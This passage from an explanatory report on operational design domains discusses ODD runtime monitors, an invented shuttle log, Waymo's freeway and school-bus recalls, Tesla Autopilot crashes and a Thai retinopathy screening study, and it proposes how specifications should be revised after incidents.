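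They consider 73% too low for a model to serve as the only on-board ODD sensor, but think a model could be useful for checking routes in advance, with people reviewing the results. The town could run a model on a video of the shuttle's route to look for faded markings. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher. Even a model with a perfect score couldn't reliably detect when rain crosses the shuttle's limit, because a label such as "light rain" doesn't distinguish 2.4 mm/h from 2.6.

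### Delay, false alarms and unlisted conditions

The ODD's definition can cause part of the delay. The shuttle's rain limit applies to a one-minute average. If a shower starts suddenly at 6 mm/h, the average takes 25 seconds to reach the limit of 2.5 mm/h, and at 15 mph the shuttle travels almost 170 metres in that time. Until then it is still inside its ODD by definition, although the rain on its lens is more than twice the limit. A warning at 1.5 mm/h would come ten seconds earlier, but would also go off in many showers that never reach the limit.

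Another way to gain time is to predict when a system is about to leave its ODD. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that learn to do this from a sequence of observations. They could also help with attributes that no sensor measures directly. For the shuttle, falling temperature and rising humidity might warn of fog. But the prediction is reliable only while those observations remain linked to fog, so engineers have to test the monitor as they would any other ML component.

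Even a low rate of false alarms can cause repeated unnecessary stops. A monitor that checks once a second and wrongly reports an exit in one check out of 10,000 would stop each shuttle unnecessarily about four times in an 11-hour day. Requiring five failed checks in a row would remove most isolated errors, but would delay a genuine stop by four seconds, or 27 metres at 15 mph. False alarms are also safe only while a fallback remains. An air taxi that wrongly detects a person can hover or fly to another site, but not indefinitely.

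An ODD monitor can't react to a condition that nobody listed, such as low sun. The shuttle's light meter might read 9,000 lux on a dry road, and every check would pass despite the glare. An out-of-distribution monitor could flag the glare if the training images contained none, but it would also flag harmless things that were new to it, much as SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected a construction worker. If neither monitor reacts, the first evidence of the problem may be a near miss.

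### Using the logs

The European Commission's rules require a driverless vehicle to record each minimal risk manoeuvre and each request to a remote operator, with the date, time, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. They don't list an ODD exit as a separate event, or require a record of the sensor readings that led to it. The shuttle's manufacturer should keep those readings too, because an engineer can't tell from "stopped for rain" whether the limit, the sensor or the forecast was wrong.

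Suppose the logs from the shuttle's first winter contain the following (all invented):

- Forty stops for low light, nearly all after three o'clock. The town's description of its winter light needs correcting, and the manufacturer has a reason to test the cameras below 2,000 lux.
- Twenty-five out-of-distribution alarms on the newly painted High Street, with every pedestrian detected. Images of it belong in the training and test data, and the monitor needs new thresholds.
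- Six stops for rain under a dripping bridge on dry days. The ODD can stay as it is, but the rain sensor needs attention.
- Two near misses in low sun with no alarm at all. The engineers should add sun angle to the ODD's attributes, write scenarios for it and decide whether to exclude it.

A log that recorded only alarms would omit the near misses. The manufacturer therefore also needs reports from passengers and the control room, and someone to check the detector's output on a random sample of uneventful journeys. Images that triggered alarms need to be weighted or kept in a separate test set, as do images of other oversampled conditions.

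If the manufacturer retrains the detector on the new images, the detector's scope changes. Engineers then have to refit any monitor that uses the detector's internal values and measure the monitor's false alarms again, even if the written ODD hasn't changed.

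## Gaps found in service: robotaxis, driver assistance and clinics

The shuttle's winter log is invented, but recall filings, crash investigations and a study of Thai clinics are real records of the same kind. Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed lanes on freeways, a road type the company claims to handle. Tesla drivers switched on Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for. Nurses in Thailand had to use an eye-screening system in rooms that didn't suit it.

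### Waymo's closed freeway lanes in spring 2026

Waymo's first public freeway rides were in November 2025, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). Its problems with closed lanes began five months later. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and recall the vehicles, even if it owns them all and the remedy is a software update. Waymo's account of the problems is therefore public, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

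On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

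Waymo says that in the May entries the system failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car that doesn't recognise the cones needs better perception, but if it recognises them and drives between them anyway, the decision is wrong and the perception may be fine. Waymo doesn't break the seven entries down by cause.

On 17 June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, all the cars with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, counts this as the fleet's sixth recall. The cars that entered work zones in the spring caused no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

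The version of the filing NHTSA received on 17 June describes the remedy only in general terms, because Waymo hadn't deployed it yet. According to the amended version of 2 July, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff help more when a car enters one. Neither version includes a test result or a pass mark, so a reader can't tell how much recognition improved.

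Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and every car had the new software by 29 June. Popa dates the return of freeway rides to late July. Both dates may be right if the cars first spent a month on freeways without public passengers.

### The autumn incidents and California's ban

The entries started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises a later recall filing in which Waymo lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three came after Waymo's second attempt at a fix, a software update on 6 November that, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.

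California's DMV cited two incidents in particular. Three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and one car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Popa dates these to 5 and 6 November. The Burlingame date is uncertain, and it determines whether the cars had the new software. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the incident in the previous week, which fits the three entries of 9 November better.

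Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar it from freeways, for both passenger rides and driverless testing. The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the corrections made after May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

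On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still developing a remedy, and its cars are staying off freeways for now. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it, in which a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

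### Why the closures were not an ODD exit

Waymo's California statement lists freeways as part of the company's declared domain, and nothing in it suggests that roadworks are excluded. Under ISO's rule for broad attributes, a freeway with roadworks is therefore inside the domain, so the closures don't count as an exit from it.

Waymo also sets narrower operating parameters, which it doesn't publish, and these may have excluded construction zones. If so, cars that entered the zones were leaving their permitted operating conditions and should have reached a minimal risk condition. Instead, Waymo describes cars that could "enter and drive at speed". That failure would be classified differently but would be just as serious.

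The ODD should include freeways with some lanes or ramps closed, but not the closed lanes themselves, where nobody is allowed to drive. The car must stay out of the closed lanes and ramps, and engineers would test this behaviour with scenarios.

This makes the spring entries failures in claimed conditions. Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had tested those conditions beforehand, because it doesn't publish its test set. By the autumn, Waymo knew about the problem and had validated a remedy, or should have, so the later entries look more like failures in conditions that were both claimed and tested. An ODD monitor wouldn't have helped in either season, because the road was a freeway on the map, the weather was allowed, and every check could have passed.

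Excluding construction zones from the ODD would have helped with some closures. The Phoenix zones were planned in advance, so the company could have checked each route against the highway agency's list of closures before the trip. For a closure that isn't on any list, the car has to recognise the cones to detect that it is leaving its domain, and it sometimes failed to recognise them.

Waymo's statement does not mention roadworks, flooded streets or police officers directing traffic by name, and Waymo issued recalls over all three within a year of the DMV approving the statement. Naming them might not have prevented any of the incidents, but it would have given the DMV an obvious reason to ask how the cars respond to each.

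### What Waymo's safety record can answer

Waymo defends itself mainly by citing its overall record. The company says its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks, and Rivers repeats its claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Its cars carry passengers on more than half a million trips a week on surface streets alone, and it reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries. Federal agencies are investigating a January crash in which one of its cars struck a child near a school, but one crash is weak evidence about the overall crash rate.

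If the 95% figure is right, it strongly supports letting the cars operate, but it is a weaker answer to the DMV, because a crash rate averaged over all driving can hide a problem in one rare condition, as the construction worker's results did for SMIRK. A car that passes through a work zone without hitting anyone also adds nothing to the crash statistics.

The lack of collisions in closed lanes is only limited evidence of safety. The filings list about 24 entries into closed lanes, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn. Even if these were independent, 24 entries without a collision would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision probability of up to about 12% per entry. They weren't independent, since at least 15 happened on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so one badly placed row of cones can lead several of them into a closed lane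 in one night.

The entries also don't give a failure rate. If Waymo's cars passed freeway closures 1,000 times that autumn, 11 entries would be a rate of about 1%, and if they passed 100,000 times, about 0.01%. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need the rate at which they enter closed lanes, including those who are drunk or who follow the car in front through a gap in the cones.

### Flooded roads and school buses

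The flood recall is a clearer case of a system detecting a condition and responding wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, but it only slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, during extreme weather.

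Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, shrank their operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This is a good emergency measure because Waymo can apply it without waiting for new software. But Waymo didn't state in the filing how much rain triggers the restriction or which roads it affects, so a city relying on the cars couldn't predict when they would stop. NHTSA told the company to amend the filing with a description of the final remedy.

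A Waymo software update dated 20 August 2025 caused some cars that had stopped for a school bus to drive on while its red lights were still flashing. The update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, so they drove on when the software classified them as blocking the school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

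In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the fix didn't eliminate them. But Waymo had deployed the faulty release widely for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query opened about 50 weeks later. At a constant rate, roughly 85% of incidents would fall in the later period, or slightly fewer allowing for school holidays. A bare majority could therefore mean that incidents became less frequent.

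Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that Waymo replied it had received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because citations depend on someone seeing the car and reporting it. Wilson also describes a violation that followed a remote operator in Michigan misidentifying a school bus, an error that a better prediction model wouldn't have corrected. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while children board and leave buses, but the company declined. That restriction would have narrowed the domain by place and time, much like the flood remedy.

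### Autopilot outside its intended roads

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, which makes it a Level 2 system. The owner's manual said its steering function was intended for limited-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but the software didn't restrict it to them. In May 2016, a driver near Williston, Florida, was using Autopilot at 74 mph on a highway with side roads when a lorry turned across his path. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died in the crash.

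The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but has no power to regulate. In its 2017 report on Williston, it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards to limit automated control to the conditions it was designed for, and develop better ways to sense whether a driver is paying attention. It also asked NHTSA to find a way to verify that manufacturers had added the safeguards.

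In March 2019, a Tesla hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, in much the same way. The driver, who died, had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. Tesla told investigators that operational design limits don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable. The NTSB disagreed and named Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing cause. It also criticised NHTSA for not developing the verification method.

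Tesla's position has some basis, because a Level 2 driver is responsible for watching the road and may know about a hazard that isn't on the car's map. But under J3016, a Level 2 feature has an ODD just as a Level 4 feature does, and Tesla had described the intended roads in its manual. Tesla's argument also relies on the driver's judgement when automation is most likely to weaken it. Enforcing an ODD was technically possible, since General Motors launched a system in 2017 that worked only on mapped, limited-access highways.

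In both Florida crashes, conditions were outside the ODD from the moment the driver switched the system on. A monitor that checked only for changes in conditions would have missed the problem, so the check has to run before the system engages. ISO 21448 would treat switching the system on in such conditions as foreseeable misuse.

Restricting Autopilot to the types of road Tesla intended it for wouldn't have prevented every crash. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot on a freeway in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into a damaged crash barrier, killing the driver. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. Tesla intended Autopilot for this type of road, so the remedies for such a crash are better lane keeping and better driver monitoring.

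NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of collisions with parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The recall's software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering function away from limited-access highways, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still switch it on on roads it was not intended for.

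The agency closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened a query into the recall, because crashes had continued and drivers could decline or reverse parts of the remedy. In October 2024, it started a separate investigation into Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. The agency asked whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor and respond properly, a question the town also needs to answer about its shuttle in low sun.

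### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports a field study of a Google system in 11 clinics in two Thai provinces in 2018 and 2019. The operating conditions there included the room, the queue of patients and the internet connection. The researchers interviewed nurses and watched them photograph patients' eyes. Before the system arrived, nurses sent the photographs to a specialist and could wait up to ten weeks for a reading. The system could return a result while the patient was still in the clinic.

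In earlier studies on stored images, the system had detected retinopathy with specialist-level accuracy. In the first six months of use, the clinics submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 393 of them (21%) as too poor to grade. Rejecting a poor image is safer than risking a wrong grade, but nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images that they thought showed the retina clearly enough.

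The most important cause was room lighting. Pupils widen in the dark, which lets the camera capture more of the retina, but only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. In the other nine, nurses took the photographs in rooms also used for other work, sometimes with other patients present.

Slow internet connections also caused delays. The software ran on remote servers, and each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload on a slow connection. At that rate, a clinic that screened 200 people, with one photograph per eye, would need about seven to ten hours to upload the images one after another. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened 100 people instead of the usual 200.

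The original study protocol required patients with ungradable images to see a specialist at a hospital. If 21% of images fail at random and each patient has two, about 38% of patients have at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in the same patients, so the share would be lower, but it can't be below 21%. For some patients, the hospital was far away and the trip meant a day without pay. Some nurses therefore discouraged people from joining the study, so the participants may not have represented the clinic's patients.

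The gap here is that the target domain included conditions the system was not designed for. The clinics needed a system that worked in a bright room on a slow internet connection, and anyone could have discovered this before installation with a light meter and a laptop. A lower error rate on gradable images would not have closed this gap. In the trial that led to the first US authorisation, far fewer participants went without a result (about 4% of those graded), though the sites and staff training were different.

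During the study, the team changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's records, and a rejected image no longer led automatically to a hospital visit. The change reduced unnecessary journeys but used some of the specialists' time that the system was meant to save.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger deployment at nine Thai primary care sites, where retina specialists also read the images. Among 7,651 patients, the system detected sight-threatening retinopathy with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The researchers still concluded that a large programme has to plan for its surroundings and workflow. The high accuracy is compatible with the rejected images, because accuracy and image rejection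 reflect different parts of the service.

### From an incident to a revised specification

After an incident, engineers usually ask first what the software did wrong. They also need to ask what a tester could have known from the specification. If the specification never mentions the condition involved, repairing the software gives the next tester no more information than the last one had. The changes in the table are proposals based on the three cases, and no regulator requires them in this form.

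| | Closed freeway lanes | Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Thai clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | The car stays out of a closure even if it has to stop or miss its exit | Drivers will try the system on any road with lane lines | A nurse takes the photographs in a shared room with an unreliable connection |
| ODD | List closed lanes, closed ramps and police traffic breaks | Turn the intended road type into a condition for switching on | Add room light and upload speed |
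| Data | Record many separate closures, by day and night, with different cones and signs | Record attempts to switch on outside the ODD, as well as crashes | Collect photographs taken by clinic staff in their own rooms |
| Pass mark | Limit entries per 1,000 closures | Limit the share of unsuitable roads on which the system engages | Limit the share of patients who leave without a result |

The narrative needs to change because several of these failures came from wrong priorities. Waymo's cars gave too much weight to other hazards and too little to the cones. Near school buses, they prioritized staying out of the way over staying still. The narrative can state which goal takes precedence, which an ODD that only lists cones and school buses does not, and testers can then write scenarios in which the goals conflict.

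New data should include situations similar to the incident. If engineers add only pictures of the ramps in Phoenix, the detector may learn to recognize only those ramps. They could instead search the logs for every time a car passed a closure, including the times without an incident. Engineers need those passes to calculate how often cars fail at closures, and some may be near misses, such as a car that braked at the last cone.

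Pass marks may need to measure something different, as well as use a different threshold. A detector can find 99% of cones in individual images while the car still drives between two of them, so the team also needs a limit on how often the vehicle enters a closure. Each closure should count once, however many cars pass it. To show with 95% confidence that cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need 2,995 varied closures without an entry. At 50 new closures a night, that would take two months, though simulation or a closed track could supply some sooner.

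The DMV hasn't published such a number. It will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections are effective and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. That leaves room for judgement, which is sensible when the evidence will be varied. But if the department and the company don't agree in advance on what counts as effective, they may argue about it after the next entry.

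### Why a software fix may not be enough

Waymo's work-zone and school-bus updates and Tesla's Autopilot update all reached the cars quickly, but regulators later had reason to ask whether each one had worked. These cases are a biased sample, since successful fixes rarely make the news, but they still suggest some reasons for caution.

A fix may cover only the version of the problem that engineers have seen. The Phoenix cars drove past closed-ramp signs, the Bay Area cars drove between cones, and the car on Interstate 280 met a rolling line of police vehicles. All three were partial freeway closures, but a test set made from the April recordings would have contained only the closed-ramp signs. Writing partial freeway closures into the ODD as a general condition gives the team a reason to look for the other kinds.

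A fix can also cause a new failure. The school-bus problem appeared when Waymo changed its prediction software, though the feature that keeps cars out of the way of buses predated that change. If a company makes its cars much less likely to pass cones, they might stop in a live lane beside a harmless cone. The team therefore has to rerun the tests for the rest of the ODD, especially those in which the changed behaviour conflicts with another goal.

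Some causes lie outside the software. Waymo's remote operator misidentified a bus, Tesla's drivers used driver assistance on the wrong roads, and the Thai clinics couldn't darken their rooms. In such cases, changing the domain or the procedure may be quicker and more reliable than changing the software, provided that somebody tells the people affected. If the shuttle's manufacturer responds to the two near misses in low sun by suspending journeys when the sun is below a certain angle, the hospital needs to know before it books afternoon appointments.
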